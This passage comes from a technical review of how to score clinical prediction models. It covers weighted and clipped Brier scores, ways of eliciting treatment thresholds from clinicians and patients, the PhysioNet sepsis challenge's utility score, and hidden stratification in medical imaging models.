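Multiplying the squared error by nine for every woman with cancer is a poor way to correct the Brier score's weights, because it makes the score improper. For a woman with a true risk of 10%, the expected score for a prediction p would be 0.1 × 9 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × p². This is lowest at p = 50%, so a model would score best by exaggerating her risk fivefold.

Zhu and colleagues put the weights on the thresholds instead, which keeps the score proper. The weights follow a beta distribution. Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, the threshold at which a missed case is seven times as bad as a false alarm, and has 95% of its weight below 43%. Beta(3,15) has the same peak but is narrower, with 95% of its weight below 33%. The narrower curve suits patients who largely agree on how bad one error is relative to the other, and the wider one suits a more varied group or a researcher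 who is less sure.

Changing the weights can greatly change the loss for an individual patient. Under equal weights, the loss for a 30% prediction is over five times as large if the tumour is malignant (0.245) as if it is benign (0.045). Under Beta(2,8), the two losses are almost the same (0.119 and 0.123), because about 80% of the weight falls on thresholds below 30%, where the surgeon would operate and so not miss the cancer.

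Like the Brier score, the weighted version splits into three parts:

weighted score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

In the weighted Brier score, miscalibration is the extra loss from using the model's predicted risks instead of the true frequencies among patients who received each prediction. Discrimination is the reduction in loss from using those true frequencies instead of assigning every patient the prevalence. Uncertainty is the loss from assigning every patient the prevalence, which is the same for every model tested on the same patients. If the model is perfectly calibrated, discrimination divided by uncertainty equals the H-measure with the same weights. The weighted Brier score therefore extends the H-measure to miscalibrated models.

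Zhu and colleagues tested the score on a million simulated patients, half of whom had a condition. Models 1 and 2 both give correct risks, but they use different predictors. Model 1 is good at finding patients who almost certainly have the condition, and Model 2 is good at finding patients who almost certainly don't. Model 3 is an overconfident copy of Model 2 that raises all risks of 30% or more and lowers the rest. (The Brier scores in the table are half the usual size.)

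| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Net benefit at 30% | 0.327 | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.089 |
| Score weighted by Beta(2,5) (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.073 | 0.076 |
| Miscalibration part | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| Discrimination part (higher is better) | 0.036 | 0.059 | 0.059 |

Beta(2,5) peaks at a threshold of 20%. At such thresholds the doctor mainly needs to know who can safely go untreated, so Model 2 is the better choice. AUROC can't distinguish any of the models, and the Brier score can't distinguish Models 1 and 2. Net benefit at 30% can't distinguish Models 2 and 3, because the distortion never moves a patient across that threshold. Only the weighted score ranks all three, although the gap between Models 2 and 3 is small.

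A second simulation changed only the calibration. One model overstated risks above 50% and another understated risks below 50%. Both had a Brier score of 0.107. With Beta(2,5) weighting, the model that overstated high risks scored 0.108, almost as well as the correctly calibrated model (0.107), while the model that understated low risks scored 0.123. The weighted score penalises miscalibration mainly where it would change treatment.

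Choosing between two models is harder when one discriminates better and the other is better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues built such a case from 3,384 biopsies of 1,612 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer. The models predicted whether the next biopsy would find high-grade cancer, so that men at low risk could skip it. The researchers fitted the models on half of the men and tested them on the other half. They trained one model on the real biopsy results. They trained the other on results with simulated errors, 15% in each direction, but also gave it an extra simulated predictor.

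| | Trained on real results | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Observed / predicted cases | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Brier score, halved (lower is better) | 0.076 | 0.078 |
| Score weighted by Beta(2,8) (lower is better) | 0.088 | 0.096 |
| Score weighted by Beta(3,15) (lower is better) | 0.084 | 0.095 |
| Net benefit of skipping biopsies, at 12.5% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

AUROC is higher for the rival, which overestimates risk and would send many men for biopsies they don't need. Both weighted scores are better for the model trained on the real results, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. The interval for the ordinary Brier score includes zero. Net benefit at 12.5% is also higher for the model trained on the real results, so the weighted scores were not needed to find the better model here. Their advantage is that they don't assume every man has a 12.5% threshold.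 The example is partly artificial, so it can't show how often the model with better discrimination has worse calibration in practice.

### A bounded range of thresholds

A clinician who uses a beta distribution to weight thresholds has to choose its peak and width, and few clinicians could say what width they had in mind. Flores, Schiff and colleagues instead ask for the lowest and highest plausible thresholds, and weight everything in between equally.

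The calculation is simple. With bounds of 5% and 40%, the analyst raises every predicted risk below 5% to 5% and lowers every risk above 40% to 40%. This is called clipping. The analyst then calculates the Brier score of the clipped risks and subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same clipping. For bounds a and b,

average cost = (Brier score of clipped risks − Brier score of clipped outcomes) / (2 × (b − a))

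A woman with a benign tumour and a predicted risk of 60%, clipped to 40%, adds (0.4² − 0.05²)/0.7, or 0.225, to the total before averaging over patients. This is the average threshold in the range, because every surgeon with a threshold in that range would operate on her unnecessarily. A 99% prediction would add the same amount. The clipped Brier score is proper but not strictly proper, because it does not penalise errors when the predicted and true risks are both above the range or both below it.

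A user sets the lower bound at the threshold below which the harm of intervening would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper bound at the threshold above which no patient would insist on so much certainty before intervention. In the discussions about ovarian tumours, these bounds were 5% and 40%. The table shows how much weight each scheme gives to that range.

| Weights | Thresholds below 5% | 5% to 40% | Above 40% |
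|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 5% | 35% | 60% |
| H-measure default, Beta(2,2) | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| Beta(2,8) | 7% | 86% | 7% |
| Beta(3,15) | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| Clipped Brier score, 5% to 40% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Clipping addresses much of the criticism by Assel and colleagues. In their main example, the Brier score ranked the specific test above the sensitive one. Clipping to thresholds between 5% and 20% reverses that order, with an average cost of 0.059 for the sensitive test and 0.093 for the specific one. The clipped score still ranks the specific test slightly ahead of treating everyone (0.093 against 0.100), while net benefit at a 5% threshold favors treating everyone. They differ because the clipped score also includes higher thresholds, and treating everyone has no net benefit at 20%.

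Flores, Schiff and colleagues also tried the score on a decision with a disputed threshold. Doctors can offer the drug tamoxifen to women at raised risk of breast cancer, and published risk thresholds for offering it range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared two regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and adapted one version to a 2% threshold during training. The adapted version had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3%, however, its clipped score was 18% better than theirs, and the result held when the bounds moved moderately. This is a fair demonstration that the choice of range can determine which model scores best, but it is weak evidence about breast cancer models, since all four had AUROCs of about 0.6 and only one had been built for the range used to compare them.

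### When the prevalence varies

When a company sells one model to many hospitals, the harms of a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation may be similar at each hospital, while the prevalence differs widely. Flores, Smith and colleagues therefore fix the threshold and average over prevalence. They call the result the decision curve analysis (DCA) log score.

For each prevalence in the range, the method reweights the test patients so that the share with the condition matches that prevalence. It then multiplies the odds of every predicted risk by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old, and calculates net benefit at the fixed threshold. The score is the average of these net benefits. The adjustment can change risks drastically. Going from transIOTA's 49% prevalence to 7.5% turns a 10% ADNEX risk into about 1%, and a woman would need an original risk of about 56% to reach the 10% threshold.

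Users set the bounds on prevalence from surveys, earlier estimates or expert advice. Prevalence can differ a hundredfold between a screening programme and a specialist clinic, so the average runs evenly over the log odds. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, about half of the weight then lies below 1 in 1,000. With this choice the whole average reduces to a log loss on clipped risks, which gives the score its name. (The published formula gives a perfect model a score of 2 at a 50% threshold, where the average should be 1. The order of models is unaffected.)

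The method assumes that patients with the condition look the same in every hospital, that patients without it do too, and that only their proportions change. ADNEX's results give some reason to doubt this, because its specificity was higher in the UK study than in transIOTA, although the studies' different definitions of cancer may explain part of the gap. The score also assumes that the model has been adjusted for prevalence, which each hospital would have to do itself.

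Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023) combine prevalence and cut-offs differently in *Applicability Area*. For each cut-off, they find the range of prevalences at which using the model beats both treating everyone and treating no one. At a 10% cut-off, with the costs that match it, ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity in transIOTA make it worth using at any prevalence from about 4% to 61%. The applicability area adds up the widths of these ranges over all cut-offs. In their diabetes data, the model with the largest area ranked only 23rd of 40 by AUROC.

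The range of prevalences for a single cut-off is useful because a hospital can check whether its own prevalence falls inside it. The total over the cut-offs is harder to defend. It gives a prevalence at which the model barely helps the same weight as one at which it helps a great deal. It also depends on the scale of the model's predicted risks, so stretching or squeezing them changes the total even if the order of the patients stays the same.

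It is possible in principle to average over both the threshold and the prevalence. Flores, Smith and colleagues found that the formula for this average contains dilogarithms, a special function few clinicians will know, and they describe the formula as opaque and slow to compute. A computer could approximate the average by trying many combinations of threshold and prevalence. The more serious problem is that a clinician could no longer see which assumption had determined the ranking.

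### How far the weights decide the answer

The width of the threshold range matters most when two decision curves cross. For the hypothetical blood marker for prostate biopsy, the curves for using the marker and for biopsying everyone cross at a threshold of about 11%. Over a plausible range of 5% to 15%, biopsying everyone has the lower average cost (0.075 against 0.077). If someone judges the highest reasonable threshold to be 20% instead, the ranking reverses for the same marker and the same men (0.089 for the marker against 0.094).

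Zhu and colleagues reply that a rough choice of weight function is usually enough, since Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) ranked their prostate models in the same order. They recommend repeating the comparison with several weight functions. This is sensible, but a headline metric still requires choosing one in advance.

Bounds are easier to discuss than the width of a beta distribution, but someone still has to choose how to weight the thresholds between them. The clipped Brier score spreads its weight evenly over the thresholds, while the clipped log loss, which Flores, Schiff and colleagues also offer, spreads it evenly over the log odds. Both count as "uniform" weighting, but between 5% and 40%, the Brier score puts half of its weight on thresholds below 22.5% and the log loss puts half below 16%.

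Kerr and colleagues object to net benefit because the best model overall may be the wrong one for a group with its own threshold. The same objection applies to all these scores, whatever their weights. Zhu and colleagues motivate their score with the example of younger and older cancer patients, who have different thresholds for surgery. But the problem arises when age affects both the threshold and the predicted risk, as it usually does.

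Users of decision curves have generally resisted summarizing a curve by the area under it, though this might seem the simplest option. Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the reluctance to a 2008 discussion by Steyerberg and Vickers, and say one reason is that the area lacks a clear interpretation.

The difficulty is that net benefit uses a true positive as its unit, so a true positive is always worth 1 and only the harm of a false positive changes with the threshold. Suppose patients agree on how bad a missed cancer is and differ only in how much they dread surgery. A woman who dreads surgery has a high threshold and gains less from a necessary operation, because she still has to go through it. Net benefit counts her gain the same as anyone else's, while the cost-weighted error values it at 1 − t, which shrinks as her threshold t rises.

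The choice of units can change which strategy scores better. Over thresholds from 1% to 20%, biopsying everyone has a slightly lower average cost than using the marker (0.0788 against 0.0794), but the marker has a slightly higher average net benefit (0.1592 against 0.1588). Averaging net benefit is the same as averaging cost with extra weight on high thresholds, because each cost is divided by 1 − t. A ranking that depended on such small margins would deserve little trust, but using the area under the decision curve as a headline metric still means choosing a weight function, even if unintentionally.

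### Use in practice

The H-measure has been used the most. Zhu and colleagues report that Hand's paper has more than 1,000 citations, and they mention a large comparison of credit-scoring methods as an application. A lack of software is not an obstacle, since Hand published code for the H-measure and Flores, Schiff and colleagues have released a Python package, briertools, for the clipped scores.

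Medicine has been slower to adopt the weighted and clipped scores. The medical examples come from the papers that propose them: a prostate dataset with simulated additions, one set of breast cancer records, and a small public sample of intensive care patients. None of these papers describes a hospital, regulator or competition that chose a model this way. An imaging or risk-prediction competition could easily try the clipped Brier score, which needs only the predicted risks, the outcomes and two bounds published before the results come in.

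## Whose priorities set the weights

Any score that takes clinical harm into account depends on someone's judgment of how bad each error is. For ADNEX, clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%. Choosing 5% means valuing the harm of an unnecessary operation at 1/19 of the benefit of treating a cancer, while choosing 40% means valuing it at 2/3, an almost thirteenfold difference.

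Van Calster and colleagues note that the weights may vary with the patient's characteristics and preferences, the healthcare system and even the clinician. Some of this variation is reasonable, since an unnecessary operation does more harm to a frail woman than to a healthy one. Some is hard to defend, as when two surgeons in one hospital would treat the same woman differently out of habit. A headline metric has to replace both kinds of variation with one set of weights.

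Some researchers avoid the question by deriving the threshold from the data, commonly by choosing the one with the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Van Calster and colleagues object that this treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and implies that the best threshold is the prevalence. For ovarian surgery, the threshold would be about 49% in transIOTA and 7.5% in the UK study. The implied harm of an unnecessary operation, relative to the benefit of a necessary one, would fall from nearly 1 to about 1/12 because the mix of patients had changed, even though the operation was no less harmful.

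### Ways to elicit a threshold

The simplest method is to ask clinicians how many unnecessary interventions they would accept for each case found. If the answer is n, the threshold is 1/(n + 1), so 19 unnecessary operations give 5%. The question is hard to answer because clinicians must combine pain, complications, anxiety and the risk of death into one number.

Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, split the question in two. A doctor rates how much they would regret failing to give a necessary treatment, from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most they could feel). They then rate their regret at giving an unnecessary treatment on the same scale. The threshold is

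t = regret at unnecessary treatment / (regret at unnecessary treatment + regret at missed treatment)

If the doctor answers 60 for a missed treatment and 30 for an unnecessary one, the threshold is 30/90, or 33%. Tsalatsanis and colleagues prefer this to the standard methods of measuring preferences, which take longer, are harder to understand and can give biased answers. They also prove that the policy with the least expected regret is the one with the highest net benefit, so the answers fit directly into a decision curve. (They say that the threshold is 100% if unnecessary treatment would cause no regret. By their own formula it should be 0%, since such a doctor would have no reason to hold back.)

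The scales are least reliable when one error is much worse than the other, as in cancer. If someone rates their regret over a missed treatment at 100, rating an unnecessary one at 5 gives a threshold of 4.8%, and rating it at 10 gives 9.1%. Few people could say with confidence whether their regret was a 5 or a 10, yet choosing 10 instead of 5 doubles the weight of a false positive.

A later web-based tool for decisions about hospice care used the same pair of scales. According to *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (2011), the tool had separate questions for patients and physicians, illustrated the scales with faces like those on a pain chart, and asked users to confirm a summary of their preferences.

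Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, developed a group method called the adapted nominal group technique. Participants list every harm of acting when no action was needed and every harm of failing to act when it was. They reword the list so that the harms don't overlap, rate how important it is to avoid each one, and discuss the ratings. Each person then divides 100 points among the harms. A person's action threshold, as a percentage, is the total they gave to the harms of unnecessary action, and the group's threshold is the average. Benefits aren't listed separately because the benefit of a correct treatment is already counted as the harm of not giving it.

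Jacobs and colleagues tried this in seven groups of postgraduate students, 95 people, most of them doctors. Four groups considered when to give the longer and more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis. Their thresholds ranged from 50% to 53% once one group had repeated the weighing, though individuals within each group varied a good deal. Two groups considered when to switch a patient to second-line HIV drugs in a poor country in the early 2000s. One arrived at 24% and the other at 46%, which it revised to 42% on a second try.

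The two HIV groups had also written different lists. The group with the 24% threshold named four harms of switching unnecessarily and seven of failing to switch, while the other group named seven and six. The second group may have cared more about unnecessary switching, or people may give more points to a longer list. Two groups are too few to tell which, but a committee using this method to set a headline metric's weights would need to find out.

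Another approach is to infer thresholds from doctors' decisions. Jacobs and colleagues gave some of the same students short descriptions of patients, for whom experts had estimated the probability of drug-resistant tuberculosis, and asked whether they would start the treatment. The threshold is the probability at which half of the students would treat. It was 36%, compared with just over 50% from the group method. Converted to odds, these thresholds imply that the students gave an unnecessary treatment about half as much weight when deciding about patients described on paper as when discussing the harms in the abstract.

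Doctors can also make very different recommendations for the same cases. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* (2010), physicians decided whether to recommend treatment for simulated patients with raised eye pressure, which can lead to glaucoma. They were most likely to recommend treatment at about the risk that experts and formal analyses support, but some recommended it in most cases and others in almost none.

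### One decision, four thresholds

The clearest evidence that a threshold depends on the method comes from Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues (*Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, 2014). They interviewed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh about patients who probably have lung tuberculosis but have a negative sputum test. The doctor has to choose between treating without proof and waiting.

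The interviewers asked the physicians to rate the harm of each error out of ten. The median ratings were 9 for leaving a sick patient untreated and 3 for treating a patient without the disease, which gives a threshold of 25%.

The researchers then calculated the harm of each error as the probability of death plus the probability of serious illness, with illness counting for less than death. In published studies, untreated tuberculosis kills about 55% of patients and leaves another 19% ill. The physicians rated that illness as about a quarter as bad as death, so the harm of a missed case is roughly 59 on a scale where certain death is 100. The harm of an unnecessary treatment is about 3.5 on the same scale, which gives a threshold of 5.9%. The researchers repeated the calculation with the physicians' own estimates of the probabilities, and again with an allowance for how much more the physicians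 would regret a death they had caused or failed to prevent than a natural one.

| Basis of the threshold | Threshold | Unnecessary treatments accepted per case treated |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' direct ratings of the two errors | 25% | 3 |
| Published rates of death and illness | 5.9% | 16 |
| Physicians' own estimates of those rates | 2.9% | 33 |
| Physicians' own estimates, with regret | 2.0% | 49 |

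The same physicians gave the highest and lowest thresholds, which imply weights that differ about sixteenfold. That is more than the gap between the most and least cautious clinicians in the ADNEX discussions.

Part of the gap comes from mistaken beliefs. The physicians put the risk of dying from the treatment at 0.7%, about eight times the published figure of 0.09%. They underestimated the risk of serious side effects, putting it at 1.5% rather than 5.8%. A stated threshold reflects both values and beliefs like these, and only the beliefs can be checked against evidence. A committee setting weights should therefore give people the facts before asking for their priorities.

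Differences between countries also depended on the method. By the direct ratings, a missed case was 8 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment in India, twice as bad in Pakistan and 1.4 times as bad in Bangladesh. With the published rates, the order reversed, and the ratios were 12 in India, 19 in Pakistan and 22 in Bangladesh. The sample was mostly young doctors, with a median of three years' experience, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to national practice. But a ranking based on Indian doctors' direct ratings would use a threshold of about 11%, compared with about 42% for one based on Bangladeshi doctors' direct ratings.

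### What patients accept

Patients often tolerate many more false alarms than professionals do, at least in cancer screening. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 75 patients and 50 healthcare professionals chose repeatedly between two versions of a bowel scan. One version found 10 percentage points more of the cancers but raised more false alarms, and the researchers varied how many more. This kind of study, called a discrete choice experiment, shows how much of one thing people will give up for another without asking them directly.

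The median participant accepted a fall in specificity of up to 45 points. About 0.2% of people screened have cancer, so this means about 2,250 extra false positives for each extra cancer found. The tipping point was 85 points for patients and 25 for professionals. For polyps, which are much more common and less dangerous, the tipping points were 55 and 15. A quarter of the participants would not trade at all in the cancer scenario, so their answers give no exchange rate.

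These numbers are hard to take at face value. A 45-point fall in specificity sounds moderate, and some participants might have chosen differently if the question had mentioned 2,250 people. Answers also vary widely in other screening studies. *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* (2025) found that members of the public would accept 205 extra false positives to save one life. It cites a breast cancer study in which the figure was about 48, and another in which 63% of women thought 500 or more was reasonable and 37% would have accepted 10,000.

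None of these figures could be used for ADNEX. A false positive in screening usually leads to further tests, while one in ADNEX can lead to a bigger operation. Some of the studies also count lives saved, and others count cancers found. Each exchange rate applies to only one decision, which is another reason medicine as a whole can't share one set of weights.

Studies of what people want from AI have mostly compared accuracy with other qualities. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a survey of dermatology patients who gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). But when citizens' juries in the UK had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, 86% to 92% of jurors chose accuracy for healthcare. These results matter for a headline metric because a ranking by any measure of errors gives explainability no weight. They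 don't show how to weight missed cases against false alarms, since accuracy lumps the two together.

Stated preferences may also differ from real ones. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2025), a choice experiment with Australian women, warns that patients are unlikely in practice to face the choices it posed and that the information given to participants may have changed their answers.

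### Room for each patient's values

Two patients with the same risk can be right to choose differently. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer patients who are considering aggressive surgery. A young patient usually gains more from successful treatment than an old one, so the young patient's threshold might be 10% and the old patient's 20%. Suppose that both have a 15% risk that the cancer will progress. If the benefit of treating a cancer that would have progressed counts as 1 for each patient, the expected gains from surgery are

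young patient: 0.15 − 0.85 × 1/9 = 0.056

old patient: 0.15 − 0.85 × 1/4 = −0.063

Surgery is the better choice for the young patient but the worse one for the old patient, even though the model correctly gives them the same risk.

Rosalind McDougall (2019) and Jonathan Birch and colleagues (2022) argue from cases like this that medical AI should leave room for each patient's values. A treatment decision depends on a probability, which a model can estimate, and on how the patient weighs the possible outcomes, which the model can't know from a scan. A system that displays only "operate" or "don't operate" has already applied someone's weights, and the patient may never learn whose. In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues (2026) similarly write that thresholds "reflect values and have ethical implications". They want researchers to state which trade-offs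 a model involves and how these influenced its development and evaluation.

The argument counts directly against systems with a fixed, hidden threshold. It counts less clearly against a headline metric, which ranks systems but doesn't decide anyone's treatment. A hospital could buy the top-ranked model, show patients their risks, and let each apply their own threshold.

The metric can still restrict patients' choices indirectly. Net benefit at a 10% threshold can't distinguish a model that gives accurate risks from one that gives 11% to everyone above the threshold. The young patient could use either model, but an old patient whose true risk was 60% would be told 11% by the second model, compare that with their own threshold of 20%, and decline an operation they would have wanted. Supporters of value flexibility therefore have reason to prefer a score that covers a range of thresholds, such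 as the clipped Brier score.

Averaging over a range of thresholds doesn't help when the models' decision curves cross between 10% and 20%. It leads to one model being chosen for both patients, and that model is the worse one for one patient's decision. How often this happens has to be measured for each group of competing models.

Sceptics can cite the tuberculosis study as evidence that people don't have stable thresholds. If the same physicians arrive at 25% or 2% depending on the question, a system that adapts to a patient's stated threshold may be adapting to the wording of a form. This is a strong objection to software that takes a threshold from a quick questionnaire, but a weaker one to a conversation in which a doctor explains the risk and the patient decides, because the patient doesn't have to give a number. Unstable answers also don't justify using a committee's weights, because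 the committee would have to use the same methods.

A better reason to limit patients' say over the threshold is that some errors harm other people. One scenario Jacobs and colleagues used was the decision, early in the pandemic, whether to isolate a person who might have COVID-19. Unnecessary isolation harms the patient, but a missed case mainly harms the people the patient infects, so the patient's preferences alone should not set the threshold. Patients have the strongest claim to set it when they bear the harm of both kinds of error, as in ovarian surgery.

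### Clinical priorities in a competition score

Competitions have to fix their weights in advance, so they are the best place to see a committee's priorities. PhysioNet, an online library of physiological data, runs an annual challenge with the Computing in Cardiology conference. In 2019 the task was to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive care. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes the design. For every hour of a patient's stay, an algorithm had to either raise an alarm or not, using up to 40 measurements such as heart rate and blood tests. The aim was to warn doctors six to twelve hours before the onset of sepsis.

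The organisers gave each hourly prediction a number of points that depended on when it came.

| Hour | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with sepsis, more than 12 hours before onset | −0.05 | 0 |
| Patient with sepsis, 6 hours before onset | +1 | 0 |
| Patient with sepsis, 3 hours after onset | 0 | −2 |
| Patient who never develops sepsis, any hour | −0.05 | 0 |

Between these times, the points rise or fall gradually. The total over all hours and patients is then rescaled:

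score = (algorithm's total − total for no alarms) / (best possible total − total for no alarms)

A perfect algorithm scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. An algorithm that does more harm than good, by the committee's weights, gets a negative score.

As with net benefit, the points imply decision thresholds. Six hours before onset, a correct alarm scores 1 point more than no alarm and a false alarm loses 0.05 points, so an alarm is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above 0.05/1.05, or 4.8%. Three hours after onset, a correct alarm avoids a 2-point loss, which lowers the threshold to 2.4%. Such low thresholds suit a committee that worries far more about late treatment than about interruptions.

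Reyna and colleagues give reasons for the direction of each reward and penalty. Delayed treatment raises the risk of death, while false alarms tire staff, lead to unnecessary antibiotics and waste hospital resources. They say they chose the values to reflect the broad realities of sepsis care, but they don't derive the 0.05 or the 2 from a survey or treatment data. They add that any hospital could choose other values. A hospital that found false alarms four times as burdensome would set the penalty at 0.2, and the threshold six hours before onset would rise to 17%.

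The organisers could score the final algorithms of 88 of the 104 teams that entered. The organisers had released training data from two US hospital systems, A and B, and tested the algorithms on hidden patients from both and from a third system, C, that no team had seen. James Morrill and five colleagues won, under the team name "Can I get your signature?". The table gives the five best official entries and a much weaker one, ARUL. The scores are from *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020), except for the last column, which is the simple average of the three hospital scores.

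| Team | Final score | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Average of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I get your signature? | 0.360 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 | 0.248 |
| Sepsyd | 0.345 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 | 0.254 |
| Separatrix | 0.339 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 | 0.224 |
| FlyingBubble | 0.337 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 | 0.222 |
| CTL-Team | 0.337 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 | 0.238 |
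| ARUL | 0.131 | 0.139 | 0.094 | 0.182 | 0.138 |

All five leaders scored below zero at hospital C. By the committee's weights, patients there would have been better off with an algorithm that never raised an alarm. ARUL scored 0.182 at the same hospital, although its final score was only about a third of the winner's.

The final score pooled all the hidden patients, and the published figures imply that hospital C had only about an eighth of the influence. If the three hospitals had counted equally, Sepsyd would have finished ahead of the winner, even with the same values for missed cases and false alarms. The weight of each hospital is a priority too, though it is easy to overlook because it follows from the number of patients in the data.

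The organisers also compared their score with AUROC using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when they are unrelated. The two measures ranked the algorithms fairly similarly at hospitals A and B (0.79 and 0.84), but the correlation at hospital C was only 0.05. Reyna and colleagues take this as evidence that traditional metrics can miss clinical utility, and they suggest considering their score for wider use in clinical care.

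Another possible explanation is that many algorithms still ranked patients tolerably well at hospital C but had the wrong cut-off for raising an alarm there. The order of the algorithms by AUROC was nearly the same at all three hospitals, with correlations of 0.94 or more, while their order by the utility score at hospital C was unrelated to their order elsewhere. Unlike AUROC, the utility score depends on the cut-off, and the teams had only data from A and B to set it. In that case, local data could have fixed some of the failure. Reyna and Clifford's follow-up fits this explanation. They combined 70 of the algorithms by vote and, at hospital C, raised an alarm only if all but one agreed. The combination did modestly better than any single algorithm at each hospital.

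They also acknowledge that hospital C may have been so different that no algorithm could have succeeded there without some of its data. Even so, the negative scores gave anyone thinking of installing the winner at a new hospital useful information that AUROC alone would not have provided.

Later challenges in the series reflected other priorities. The 2022 challenge, on heart murmurs, used a score that added up the costs of screening, treatment and diagnostic errors. Measuring harms in money makes them easy to add, but it favours the point of view of whoever pays. The 2025 challenge, on Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, treated the task as triage. Algorithms chose which patients should get a limited number of blood tests, and were scored on how many of the true cases they included. Because the number of tests is fixed, the designers of such a score don't have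 to judge the harm of a false alarm. They do have to choose a testing capacity, and one clinic may be able to test twice as many patients as another.

Once a committee has published its weights, others tend to reuse them. *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting* (2024) tested a model with the 2019 score and kept the original values of 1, −0.05 and −2, although hospitals were free to choose their own. To find how best to use the model in a clinical setting, the researchers also looked at the share of patients who triggered an alarm, the false positives, and how many hours of warning the model gave.

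### Whose preferences count, and what an average means

Anyone who designs a metric to reflect its users' priorities has to specify who those users are. A false sepsis alarm takes up the nurse's time, exposes the patient to unnecessary antibiotics, uses hospital capacity, and costs an insurer or health service money. The patient also bears nearly all the harm of a missed case. Clinicians are the easiest group to ask, and they write many of the marking schemes for medical language models. They know more about the consequences of errors than most patients do, but the bowel scan study suggests that their values are a poor substitute for patients' values.

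Informed patients should have the main say in decisions about their own treatment, and clinicians should supply the facts. Hospitals have a legitimate claim when errors use up staff time or beds that other patients need. Payers can reasonably ask whether a system is worth its price, but that is a separate question from which system's errors are less harmful.

Even within one group, someone has to combine the answers, and the result depends on which quantity they average. Suppose one clinician has a threshold of 5% and another 40%. Their average threshold is 22.5%. But the first accepts 19 unnecessary operations per cancer and the second 1.5, and the average of those, 10.25, corresponds to a threshold of 8.9%. Averaging the harm of an unnecessary operation relative to a missed cancer, which is 1/19 for the first clinician and 2/3 for the second, gives a threshold of 26.5%. A committee could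 pick the average that suited it, and a model that was best at 8.9% might not be best at 26.5%.

The median avoids this problem. In a group with an odd number of members, the person in the middle is the same whether the scale is thresholds, accepted operations or relative harms. But a median depends on who is in the group. In the bowel scan study, the overall median of 45 points came from a sample with three patients for every two professionals. The tipping point was 85 for patients and 25 for professionals, so 45 describes neither group, and a different mix of recruits would have changed the median.

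An average threshold may also match no patient's preference. Suppose half of the patients would choose surgery once their risk reaches 5%, and the other half only once it reaches 40%. The average threshold of 22.5% would deny surgery to the first half at risks between 5% and 22.5%, and recommend it to the second half, who don't want it, at risks between 22.5% and 40%. Using this threshold to rank models does less damage than using it to treat patients, but it rewards accuracy around 22.5%, where none of these patients would change their decision.

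For this reason, a range of thresholds usually summarizes a group more fairly than an average does, provided that the range covers the thresholds of the people the model will affect. The 5% to 40% range for ADNEX came from discussions with clinicians. Women who face the operation might give a similar range, or they might accept many more unnecessary operations for each cancer found, just as patients in the screening study accepted many more false alarms. Researchers would need to ask them before using the range to rank models.

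## Failures that a single number hides

Even if everyone agreed on how to weight the errors, a headline metric would still be an average over patients, so good results for common cases can hide bad results for rare ones. The average can also hide poor performance for patients in one range of risk. When a model updates its predictions throughout a hospital stay, it can hide warnings that come too late to help.

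### Groups that nobody has labelled

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a neural network built from a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without one, and the positive predictive values were 90% and 60%.

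About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly measured performance on already treated patients. The network had probably learned to recognise the drain as well as the collapsed lung. Software could be most useful for finding untreated cases, which can be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term hidden stratification for cases where a model performs differently on groups that nobody has labelled in the data. For example, a network for finding hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed all 38 and caught the rest, its sensitivity would still have been 94%.

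A large gap between a model's overall performance and its performance on one condition isn't always dangerous. On X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders, one model's AUROC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The researchers thought this gap was unlikely to matter, because the disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

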